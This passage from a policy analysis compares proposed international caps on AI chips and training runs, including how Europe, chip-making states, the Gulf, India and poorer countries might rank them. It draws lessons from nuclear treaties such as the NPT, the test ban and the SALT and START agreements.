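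So the cap could start to hurt Mistral in about two years, if the campus opens on time and Mistral gets a large part of it. American developers would hit the cap first. Suppose a European developer's largest run is a tenth of the cap and grows fivefold a year, as the leading runs have. It would reach the cap in about 17 months, and its American rivals couldn't exceed the cap in the meantime. Without the cap, those rivals would keep making their runs larger, and the European developer would have to outspend them to catch up.

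A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be much worse for Mistral, which would have to stop training large models almost immediately while American companies kept the better models they already had. Even if the cap were set at the AI Act's figure of 10^25, about 3,200 chips would be enough to reach it in 90 days. Europe can accept that figure as a threshold for requiring paperwork and testing, but it would be a poor choice for a ban.

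### American data centres on European soil

American data centres in Europe would use some of Europe's allowance if a holdings cap counted chips by location, but not if it counted them by owner. The table shows the difference for an equal ceiling of 2 million chips, treating Europe as a single party. It assumes that American companies own 600,000 (an invented number) of the million chips in Europe, and that European companies would own all the gigafactories.

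| | Counted by location | Counted by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's total now | 1.0 million | 0.4 million |
| Room under the ceiling | 1.0 million | 1.6 million |
| Total with all seven gigafactories | 2.5 million, over the limit | 1.9 million, within it |

Counting by location could be even worse for Europe, because American companies could move some of their surplus chips there and use up the spare room under its ceiling before the gigafactories opened. Europe should therefore insist on counting by owner, unless each EU member had its own ceiling. With separate ceilings, the 27 members could hold 54 million chips between them, and other parties would surely object.

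The choice is less clear under a freeze. Counting by owner would limit European companies to 400,000 chips. Counting by location would limit Europe to a million, and its governments could then favour their own companies as American owners left or retired old chips.

Ownership already matters in the gigafactory competition. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, wants the EU to exclude consortia that non-European cloud companies dominate or control. If the EU refuses, some gigafactories might count as American under an ownership rule. Counting chips by who uses them would also cause problems. The Loughton site's chips would have counted as American as long as Microsoft rented them, even though the site belongs to Nscale, a British company.

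### The states that make the chips

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to manufacture processors for Nvidia and others, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory. Japan's Tokyo Electron supplies other chipmaking equipment. The revenue figures below are approximate conversions from the companies' accounts and are about two years old. They include sales for phones, computers and cars, so they are a better guide to the firms' size than to what a cap would cost them.

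| State | Company | Revenue in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML | $31 billion |
| Taiwan | TSMC | $90 billion |
| South Korea | SK Hynix | $49 billion |
| South Korea | Samsung | $220 billion, much of it from phones and appliances |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron | $16 billion, year to March 2025 |

Trade figures are a closer measure of the revenue at stake. According to Federal Reserve data, Taiwan exported about $30 billion of servers, graphics processors and related parts to the United States in the second quarter of 2025, or around 13.5% of its economic output for the quarter. Its exports of these goods to all countries equaled about 23% of output, up from less than 5% in early 2022. The customs categories include some products unrelated to AI and omit some AI-related ones.

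A freeze would limit these companies to making replacements, about 5 million chips a year in the earlier example. TSMC and SK Hynix sell something for every new AI chip, so their AI sales would fall roughly in line with the number made. ASML and Tokyo Electron could do worse, because they sell chipmaking machines, and factories equipped for the 2026 output of more than 23 million chips would need no new machines to make 5 million. Both firms would still earn money from servicing old machines and from customers who make other kinds of chips.

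Korean memory makers might lose less than the others under a freeze. H100-equivalents don't measure memory, so owners could replace old chips with ones that have the same speed and much more memory.

A production cap would affect the group unevenly. It would raise chip prices, and TSMC and SK Hynix might earn more by selling less, as oil exporters sometimes have, if Nvidia didn't keep the extra money. ASML couldn't gain this way, because chipmakers wouldn't buy machines to make chips that a treaty forbids. The cap would also need Taiwan's cooperation, and China would object to Taiwan signing as a state.

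A run cap would affect these companies only through demand, as it would Nvidia. The effect would probably be small at first if the cap were near today's largest runs, and much larger if it were 10^24 FLOP. Under the higher cap, the memory makers would be fairly safe because inference needs a lot of memory.

South Korea has a second reason to oppose a freeze. Epoch AI's database lists a planned 3-gigawatt data centre there, with roughly 5 million H100-equivalents around 2028, about five times what all of Europe had at the end of 2025. The Netherlands has much less at stake as a chip buyer. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists 18 EU members in the joint gigafactory purchase, and the Netherlands isn't one of them. In EU negotiations, the Netherlands, France and Germany would all argue against a freeze, the Netherlands to protect ASML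 and the other two to protect their data centres.

### Likely rankings

These rankings assume a run cap near today's largest runs and an equal ceiling above Europe's present stock.

| Group | Likely order | Support |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Run cap, equal ceiling, freeze | Moderate: a law and spending plans |
| Britain | Run cap, equal ceiling, freeze | Weaker: spending plans and ministers' statements |
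| Taiwan and South Korea | Run cap, production cap with generous quotas, freeze, equal ceiling | Weak: commercial interests only |
| Netherlands and Japan | Run cap, with the other caps far behind | Weak: commercial interests only |

The equal ceiling is an uncertain second choice for Europe. It would leave room for new data centres, but it would idle most American chips, and European companies rent much of their computing from American firms. They could lose those services years before Europe had built replacements. The equal ceiling is probably the worst option for the chip-making states, because American owners would have 12.4 million idle chips to sell, and buyers elsewhere could buy those instead of new ones.

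The evidence is strongest for the EU preferring a cap on training runs, since it has written a FLOP threshold into law and is trying to buy more chips. But that doesn't show that it would accept a ban on large runs. The chip-making states would probably earn most without any cap, so they would accept one only if they feared advanced AI, or pressure from Washington, more than lost sales.

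## How would India, the Gulf states and the rest of the Global South rank them?

The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Almost all of them would probably rank a freeze last, because it would keep them near the small number of chips they have now. They would disagree about which limit to rank first. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are buying many chips and would probably prefer a run cap near the size of today's largest runs. India, Brazil and the states with almost no chips have more to gain from an equal ceiling, although the choice is close for India. As before, these rankings are inferences.

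### Who has chips and who plans to buy them

In the earlier example, states other than the United States and China have 3.6 million of the world's 20 million chips, and about a million of those are in Europe. The remaining 2.6 million include all the chips in Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, as well as those in the Malaysian data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rest of the Global South must therefore have far fewer than 2.6 million.

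Most countries have no AI data centre. The Oxford researchers whose count Sherman cited searched the listings of nine large cloud companies at the end of 2024 and found AI computing in only about 32 countries, with almost none in Africa or South America. Their method would miss a university's own machines, but those are rarely large.

The Gulf states' chip holdings are growing fastest. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which works out to roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents per company.

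India and Brazil are spending public money on computing for their own researchers and companies. By late 2025 India's government had arranged access to about 38,000 chips through its IndiaAI Mission. Private data-centre companies own the chips, some of which are slower than an H100, and rent them out at subsidised prices. Brazil's 2024 AI plan set aside about 23 billion reais over four years, partly for a public supercomputer.

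Private companies have announced far bigger projects in all four countries. The table uses the gigawatt figures that Europe 2031 lists. The chip columns are rough conversions based on Epoch AI's estimates for the planned campuses in France (about 2028) and Abu Dhabi (about 2030). The last column divides 20 million chips equally among the world's people.

| Country | Announced | With chips of about 2028 | With chips of about 2030 | Allowance per head |
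|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW | 6.5 million | 20 million | 27,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | 4.6 million | 14 million | 85,000 |
| India | 5 GW | 6.5 million | 20 million | 3.5 million |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | 3.3 million | 10 million | 500,000 |

Some of these projects will probably never open, and Europe 2031 warns that very large ones may be riskier in these countries than in the United States or Europe. It still expects countries outside the United States, China and Europe to have about 11% of the world's capacity by the end of the decade, and forecasts that the world total will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. An 11% share would then be around 40 gigawatts, more than the whole world had at the start of 2026. A freeze would prevent most of this growth.

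### The Gulf states

An equal ceiling would take no chips from the UAE or Saudi Arabia today, but it could ruin their plans. If every state could hold 2.0 million chips, China's present number, and the treaty counted chips by location, the Abu Dhabi campus could reach only a tenth of its planned size. Counting by owner might not help, because American companies would be idling chips at home to meet their own country's ceiling and would have none to spare for Abu Dhabi. An allowance per head would be worse, since G42 alone has had permission to buy about three times as many chips as the whole UAE would be allowed.

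A run cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would limit only the largest models, so the campus could still open at full size and sell computing to customers abroad. If G42 bought all the chips allowed by its 2025 licence and used them for nothing else, a run at the cap would take about five and a half months. The finished campus could in principle do a run more than a hundred times larger, so the cap would eventually matter if the UAE wanted to build the world's best models itself. Until then, the cap would mostly restrain American and Chinese companies.

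A training cap of 10^24 FLOP would already be too low for Abu Dhabi. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, the institute could keep Falcon but couldn't train another model with that much compute.

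The Gulf states would probably rank a high cap on training runs first, an equal ceiling on chip holdings second and a freeze last. They would put the equal ceiling first if it were high enough for their data center campuses, but a ceiling that high would hardly limit anyone else either.

### India and Brazil

India's public programme has about 40,000 chips, like one of the states in the earlier examples, so in 90 days it could complete at most a quarter of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run. In practice many users share the chips, so India isn't close to a cap at that level. The cap wouldn't restrict the programme now and might help it catch up. Suppose the programme's stock grew 2.5-fold a year while the largest American runs grew fivefold. Without a cap, those runs would go from four times the size of India's largest possible run today to about 17 times after two years. With the cap, India could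 match the largest American runs in about eighteen months.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP on training runs would immediately give India parity in new training, but Indian companies would still face American and Chinese models trained before the cap, which they couldn't legally match. A government that wants to stop depending on foreign models would have reason to refuse such a cap.

Unlike the run cap, an equal ceiling gives India the right to hold as many chips as the United States. A ceiling of 2.0 million chips is about 50 times the size of India's public programme, but well below the 6.5 million or more that its announced private projects could hold. India should accept that loss and rank the ceiling first if it mainly cares about its standing next to Washington and Beijing, but the run cap is better if it mainly wants computing power for its economy.

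India would do better under an allowance per head, which would give it the largest total of any country. Its diplomats have practice arguing for this kind of rule, having long demanded in climate talks that each country's share of emissions reflect its population. The United States and the Gulf states would have the most to lose under it, so India might find few allies among the richer buyers of the Global South.

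Brazil's announced projects are about half the size of India's, so a ceiling of 2.0 million would restrict it less. Brazil would probably rank the equal ceiling first, with fewer doubts than India.

### States with almost no chips

For a state with a few hundred chips, a freeze would be more an insult than a large practical loss. A state that has 300 chips and expected to have 3,000 in five years would forgo 2,700 chips, worth about $84 million at 2025 prices. That is a small amount in a treaty about tens of millions of chips, but it could still mean that the country never trains a model in its own languages on its own machines.

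An equal ceiling on each country's chip holdings would be higher than the number of chips a poor state could ever afford. It might make chips cheaper, if Washington let American owners sell their idle ones abroad. If chips counted toward the ceiling of the country where they are located, a poor state could also use its spare allowance to host foreign companies' chips for a fee. Running its own chips or hosting foreign ones would require reliable electricity, which many of the poorest countries lack.

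However, these states rent nearly all the AI they use. A bank in Nairobi that uses an American model depends on chips in other countries. A ceiling of 2.0 million would cut the world's working chip stock from 20 million to about 7.6 million at first, and the price of AI services would probably jump. A run cap would not restrict those services. That could be enough for a government to rank the run cap first if it worries more about next year's prices than about owning chips.

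Unless the run cap is very low, its level hardly affects what a state with a few hundred chips can do itself. With 300 chips, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 130 years, while a run of 10^24 FLOP would take a little over three months.

A production cap could be almost as bad as a freeze for these states. They could still buy chips, but new ones would be scarce, and they would be bidding against Google and Abu Dhabi.

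The inferred orders below assume a ceiling of 2.0 million and a run cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Group | Likely order | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Run cap, equal ceiling, freeze | A ceiling high enough for their campuses |
| India | Equal ceiling, run cap, freeze | Confidence that its private projects will open |
| Brazil | Equal ceiling, run cap, freeze | The loss of rented American computing |
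| States with almost no chips | Equal ceiling, run cap, freeze | Dearer AI services, or idle chips that never reach them |

### What these governments have asked for

Governments in the Global South have publicly asked for access to AI and the capacity to build it. In their joint declarations, they say much less about limits.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed it, including India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, the United States and China. They agreed that AI resources should be more affordable and easier to get, and took note of a voluntary charter on spreading them. On security, they mentioned voluntary measures led by industry and "appropriate policy frameworks". The text sets no limit on chips or training. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’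 AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) points out that it contains no concrete commitments. Because the United States and China both had to accept the wording, it is weak evidence of what India would have written alone.

The BRICS group, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and the UAE, has gone further. In a July 2025 statement, its leaders said that all countries "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI" and called for easier access to AI technology and "critical components", which presumably include chips. They met in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his essay, and promised to carry out that statement, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). They also want a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation*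 (2026) describes passages on AI in energy, finance, industry and intellectual property, none of which involves a cap.

A government that took the right to develop AI seriously would find a freeze very hard to sign. That right also conflicts somewhat with a run cap, especially a low one. But the BRICS leaders also warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, could deepen inequality and create new kinds of dependence if only a few actors had it. That worry is a reason to support a run cap, which would hold those actors back. The leaders didn't propose one, and asked only that AGI research be ethical and its use responsible.

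The same priorities appeared at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This result combines rich and poor governments, so it doesn't show what the Global South alone would put first.

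The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that the meeting's chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, saw growing agreement that countries need to build capacity and that access alone isn't enough. Access and capacity favour different caps. A freeze would let a country keep renting foreign AI but stop it from building much of its own. An equal ceiling would leave it room to build but make rented AI scarcer. A high cap on training runs would leave room for both, so these governments may find it easier to defend than their interest in parity would suggest.

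These governments' silence on caps doesn't necessarily mean they oppose them. Military uses of AI are outside the UN Dialogue's mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, and the BRICS leaders confined their 2025 statement to civilian AI. Negotiators would more likely discuss a cap in security talks between Washington and Beijing, where most of these governments have no seat.

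### China's new organisation

China has offered these countries a seat in another body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to create when they signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Brazil and Russia, according to the Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Oman also joined as a founding member, according to Ameerudheen (2026), *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That makes at least 37 signatories. China's announcements don't name India, the UAE or Saudi Arabia among them,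 though they don't list every country.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) says the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's purpose is to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as a purpose. Neither mentions limits on chips or training runs.

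A government gives up little by joining the organisation, so membership is weak evidence of its views on caps, though it could matter more in a negotiation. President Xi called the organisation an answer to the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). If China wanted support for an equal ceiling, it would find a receptive audience there among countries that would give up no chips. A freeze would be much harder for China to propose to them.

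### Restraining states that don't sign

All these rankings assume that the states get a choice. Under the MIRI draft, many would have to either join and accept a cap on training runs or stay out and face something close to a freeze.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a treaty against superintelligence can work without every country. If the United States, China and the states that make the chips signed, they could stop selling chips and chipmaking machines to everyone else. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would also gather their own chips in monitored data centres, so that outsiders couldn't rent them for forbidden training, and would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere in the world.

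A state that still tried to build superintelligence would face escalating action, from sanctions to cyberattacks to the seizure or disabling of its hardware. If a country merely stayed outside, members could ban imports of its AI services and restrict its access to the raw materials it needs. Countries that joined would get technical help, shared costs and some use of the coalition's computers. The team concedes that small countries may still hesitate, because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies.

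Much of this seems practical, because a state that imports its chips has no good substitute if all the major suppliers refuse to sell. If its chips last four years and it bought them at a steady rate, half would be gone two years after sales stopped and the rest after four. The United States has already tried a milder restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers and capped chip exports to most of them, including India, Brazil and the Gulf states, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

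The coalition's hold would weaken as algorithms improved. If they improve threefold a year, as assumed earlier, a run that takes 160,000 chips today would take about 220 after six years, which even a very small buyer might have. The team acknowledges that research outside the coalition could eventually wipe out the coalition's advantage in chips, though it expects this to take many years. Its restrictions on research are meant to slow this process, and would require supervising scientists much more closely than data centres.

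The political objection is that two countries would set terms for nearly 200, through their seats on the council and their inspectors' veto over training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Suppose a university in Lagos wanted to train a 7-billion-parameter model of Nigerian languages on a trillion tokens. That would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, well below what anyone considers dangerous today, but either country's inspectors could veto it. If Nigeria stayed out of the treaty, the university and Nigerian hospitals would have trouble buying chips at all.

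Governments have objected to this kind of arrangement in general terms. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, says in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone". Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the BRICS summit that the Global South must stop being a "rule-taker" and become a "rule-shaper", according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the concentration of computing already limits other countries' influence over the rules; the MIRI draft would make that informal limit a legal one.

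The team's best reply is that superintelligence would endanger people in Lagos as much as people in California. If one reckless project anywhere could kill everyone, no state can reasonably claim a right to run it, and a treaty delayed until every state consents may come too late. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, calls agreement among the UN's 193 members "almost impossible".

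That reply is a better justification for stopping dangerous runs than for withholding chips from hospitals. The team would say that nobody can tell what unsupervised chips are doing, and that a state can get supervised ones by joining. But a government that joins to avoid losing its chip supply has had little say in the terms. It also has to rely on the two leading AI powers' judgment about which training is too dangerous.

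The Gulf states would probably join the agreement proposed by the MIRI team, since their data centres depend on American chips and customers. India would be harder to persuade. The team wants its agreement to have at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India has refused to sign that treaty for more than half a century because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else.

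## What do nuclear treaties show about limits that leave stockpiles in place?

India has been explaining its objections to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for almost sixty years. Its statements help show which features of a treaty cause resentment, and whether a cap on chips or training runs would share them. Other nuclear agreements resemble particular AI caps more closely than the NPT does.

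### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. China had first tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. India first tested in 1974 and could join only by giving up its weapons. Moving the date would take an amendment, which any of the five could block.

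Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them (Article II). They also accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Article III). The five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others make them (Article I), but Article III doesn't require them to accept inspections.

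In return, all parties have an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those that can should help the others do so (Article IV). Article VI requires every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline and no limit on the number of warheads, so a nuclear-weapon state could double its arsenal without exceeding any numerical limit in the treaty.

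The treaty originally had a term of 25 years. In 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

### India's grievance

India objected before the treaty was finished. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) contains a speech by India's delegate, V.C. Trivedi, about a joint American and Soviet draft. He said the draft gave the nuclear powers a licence to go on making weapons while it stopped everyone else. Disarmament appeared in the draft's preamble but not in its articles, and Trivedi saw no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other".

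India's alternative would have left existing stockpiles alone, which makes it particularly useful for comparing AI caps. Trivedi wanted all states to stop making nuclear weapons, which would have frozen arsenals at their 1967 level and left the great powers with thousands of warheads and India with none. He also wanted the same inspections for everyone, and a separate article committing the nuclear powers to disarmament. The final treaty has such an article, but it doesn't stop the five nuclear powers from making weapons or subject them to the same inspections as other states.

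The UN General Assembly endorsed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's 1969 reprint of the treaty. The IAEA lists India, Brazil, France and Saudi Arabia among the states that abstained. Brazil, France and Saudi Arabia have since joined.

The 1995 extension sharpened India's complaint. That October its foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, told the UN that the original idea had been a balance in which states without the weapons wouldn't seek them and states with them wouldn't improve them or build more. *Negotiating the CTBT*, by Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador in the 1996 disarmament talks, quotes him as saying that this balance "was never honoured".

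India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) argued that if nuclear deterrence keeps Western countries safe, nobody has explained why it wouldn't work for India. He said that many countries without nuclear weapons rely on an ally's, and that only Africa and southern Asia lay outside such protection. He called these different standards of national security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

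Singh claimed that India could have stopped short of openly building weapons if the 1995 extension hadn't made the five arsenals permanent. That claim deserves some caution because he was justifying tests his government had just carried out. Two years later, as foreign minister, he put the complaint about Article VI more precisely. In *Indian Statement on the NPT*, Singh (2000) told parliament that the five were supposed to have a special responsibility to disarm and had turned it into "a permanent special right" to possess the weapons.

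India acted on both interest and principle. According to *NPT@50*, published by IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, India changed its negotiating position after China's first nuclear test, amid calls at home for an Indian bomb. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a top-secret note of April 1968, the prime minister's adviser Haksar wrote that India should judge the treaty "in terms of our own interests". In the same paragraph, he recalled that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was unequal. Because India had reasons of both interest and principle to refuse the treaty, its case can't show how much principle alone would have mattered.

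### What states without weapons gained

The usual defence of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it protects states without nuclear weapons from one another. A country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same, even if five distant powers keep theirs. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty helped hold the number down, as did alliances, cost and American pressure.

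Graham and Shaw (1998) list concern about international security among the reasons the parties extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1995. Thomas Graham led the American effort to win that extension, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but the votes of other states support him. The treaty now has 191 parties. In a UN committee, 164 countries voted to call on the remaining states to join without nuclear weapons, and only India, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Madhyamam's *India votes against United Nations draft resolutions on NPT*.

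India stood to gain much less from the Non-Proliferation Treaty than most states did. Its neighbour China already had nuclear weapons, which the treaty allowed it to keep, and Pakistan never joined. A typical member in Africa or Latin America had no nuclear-armed neighbour and could expect the treaty to keep it that way.

Chip-poor states could benefit similarly from an AI treaty if it prevented a disaster that would harm them too. A run cap would protect them fairly directly, by forbidding the training runs that people fear. A freeze would protect them less, since the United States could still use its existing chips for a run far larger than any so far.

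### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their latest conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate obstacle was a dispute over Iran. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Vietnam's Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the draft forward.

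The long-running dispute over disarmament continued at the same time. The United States, Russia and China criticised each other's arsenals, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the provisions that disappeared or became weaker, including a moratorium on making material for bombs and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep the weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

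The failure changed nobody's legal obligations. States without nuclear weapons have complained about Article VI for decades, but almost all have stayed in the treaty. Brazil, for example, belongs to a group of six countries that criticised the nuclear powers' inflexibility after the conference. The record suggests an unequal treaty can last a long time if most members get something from it, although they may stop agreeing to anything new.

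### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a closer match for a cap on training runs. It forbids nuclear explosions, which states use to develop and check their weapons, but doesn't limit how many weapons they have. India rejected the treaty even though its rule is the same for every state.

India was the first country to propose a test ban, in 1954. In 1996 it was still willing to negotiate one if the treaty included a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons, according to a United Nations (1996) summary of a press briefing. The nuclear powers wouldn't accept a timetable.

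India also thought the ban covered too little. By Singh's count, the five nuclear-weapon states had carried out more than 2,000 tests by 1996, and India one. The five had enough data to keep improving their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Outlook India, a news magazine, reported that India wanted to drop the word "explosion" from the treaty so that it would ban these methods too. Ghose told the negotiators on 20 June that the draft reflected the "technological preferences" of the nuclear-weapon states, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). Iran's delegate made much the same objection to simulations.

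In the same speech, Ghose gave a more practical reason. She said India's neighbours were continuing their weapons programmes, so India couldn't accept restraints on its own capability while other countries refused to eliminate theirs. A test ban would have stopped India near the start of its programme, when the five nuclear-weapon states were already near the end of theirs.

The dispute over how the treaty would take effect made matters worse. India announced it wouldn't sign and withdrew its monitoring stations on 26 June. Two days later, a new clause in the draft required 44 named states, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Foreign Minister Gujral (1996), in *Statement re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, told parliament that India couldn't accept wording that put an obligation on it, even indirectly. He blamed the lack of consensus on the nuclear powers' wish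 to keep their "nuclear hegemony".

India blocked the draft Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, where negotiators decided by consensus. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, said India was insincere and only wanted to preserve its option to build nuclear weapons, according to RFE/RL (1996), an American-funded broadcaster. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. Thirty years later it still isn't in force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

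Later events partly supported Ledogar's view. After its 1998 tests, India declared a voluntary moratorium, and Singh wrote that India already met the treaty's basic obligation. The ban was much easier for India to accept once it had the test results it wanted. That doesn't make the earlier complaint false, since the five had also finished their main testing before they supported a ban. But it does suggest that a state's view of a limit on an activity depends heavily on how much of that activity it has already done.

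A run cap of 10^24 FLOP would have the same problem if companies could keep their existing larger models, as the MIRI draft allows. Small experiments could also improve American companies' methods, much as simulations improve warheads.

A cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is different, because most states are still well below it. A closer parallel is the 1974 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That limit stopped the largest tests but allowed smaller ones. A high cap on training runs would likewise restrict American developers well before Indian ones.

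### The proposed cut-off of bomb material

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile material. Since the 1990s, governments have discussed a treaty to end its production for weapons. In March 1995 the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon reported that the Geneva conference had agreed on a mandate to negotiate a non-discriminatory and verifiable ban. States disagreed about whether the treaty should also cover material they already had, so Shannon left this out of the mandate's wording and recorded that any delegation could raise it during the talks.

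Those negotiations have hardly begun. Pakistan has blocked them since 2009. It argues that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's larger stock of material, and it wants any treaty to deal with existing stocks as well. It also objects to a 2008 decision by the countries that export nuclear technology, which let India buy uranium abroad for its civilian reactors. Pakistan says this lets India save its own uranium for weapons.

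India had objected for thirty years to the head start that the NPT gave other states, but it was open to a fissile material cut-off treaty. Singh said in 1998 that India was ready to negotiate one, provided that it was universal and non-discriminatory. A cut-off would preserve India's own head start over Pakistan, though India would say, with some justice, that this limit at least applied to everyone.

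A production cap on AI chips would also leave existing stocks alone, but those stocks would stop being useful much sooner. An AI chip is useful for perhaps four years, while plutonium-239, the kind used in bombs, has a half-life of 24,000 years. Pakistan's objection would therefore apply to a chip production cap only for the first few years, and a chip-poor state should worry more about its share of new chips.

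### Equal ceilings between equals

The United States and the Soviet Union started by freezing their numbers of land-based long-range missile launchers. SALT I, their 1972 agreement, held the Americans at 1,054 and the Soviets at about 1,600. The Americans could accept fewer launchers because they had more bombers and more warheads on their missiles, which the freeze didn't count. Many senators still disliked the difference, and Congress passed a resolution asking the president to ensure that no future treaty held the United States to a lower level than the Soviet Union.

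The next agreement, SALT II in 1979, limited each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, later falling to 2,250. The Senate never approved it, but later treaties also set equal limits. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads, and New START in 2010 allowed 1,550. New START expired in February 2026. Flatoff and Kimball report that Russia has offered to respect its limits for another year.

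Equal ceilings were acceptable partly because they required similar cuts from both sides. Just before START, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a little over 10,000 strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules, so each had to give up roughly 40%. An equal ceiling on chips at China's level would require the United States to give up 86% of its stock and China to give up nothing. The nuclear treaties show that rivals with similar stockpiles can agree to equal limits, but not that a country with seven times its rival's stock would do so.

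China's nuclear policy is a better test. Outside estimates for 2025 put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads and the American military stockpile at about 3,700. That ratio of about six to one is close to the 7.2 to one in chips. At the 2026 conference, the United States called for arms control talks that would include China. China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, said his country had "no interest" in them. He accused Washington, without naming it, of trying to shift the duties that came with the largest arsenal onto others.

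If Beijing reasoned the same way about chips, it would reject a freeze and ask the United States to cut first. But export controls stop China from getting as many chips as it wants, whereas it can build as many warheads as it likes and so has little reason to bargain while it catches up. It could therefore refuse a warhead freeze and accept a chip freeze without contradicting itself.

### How well the comparisons fit

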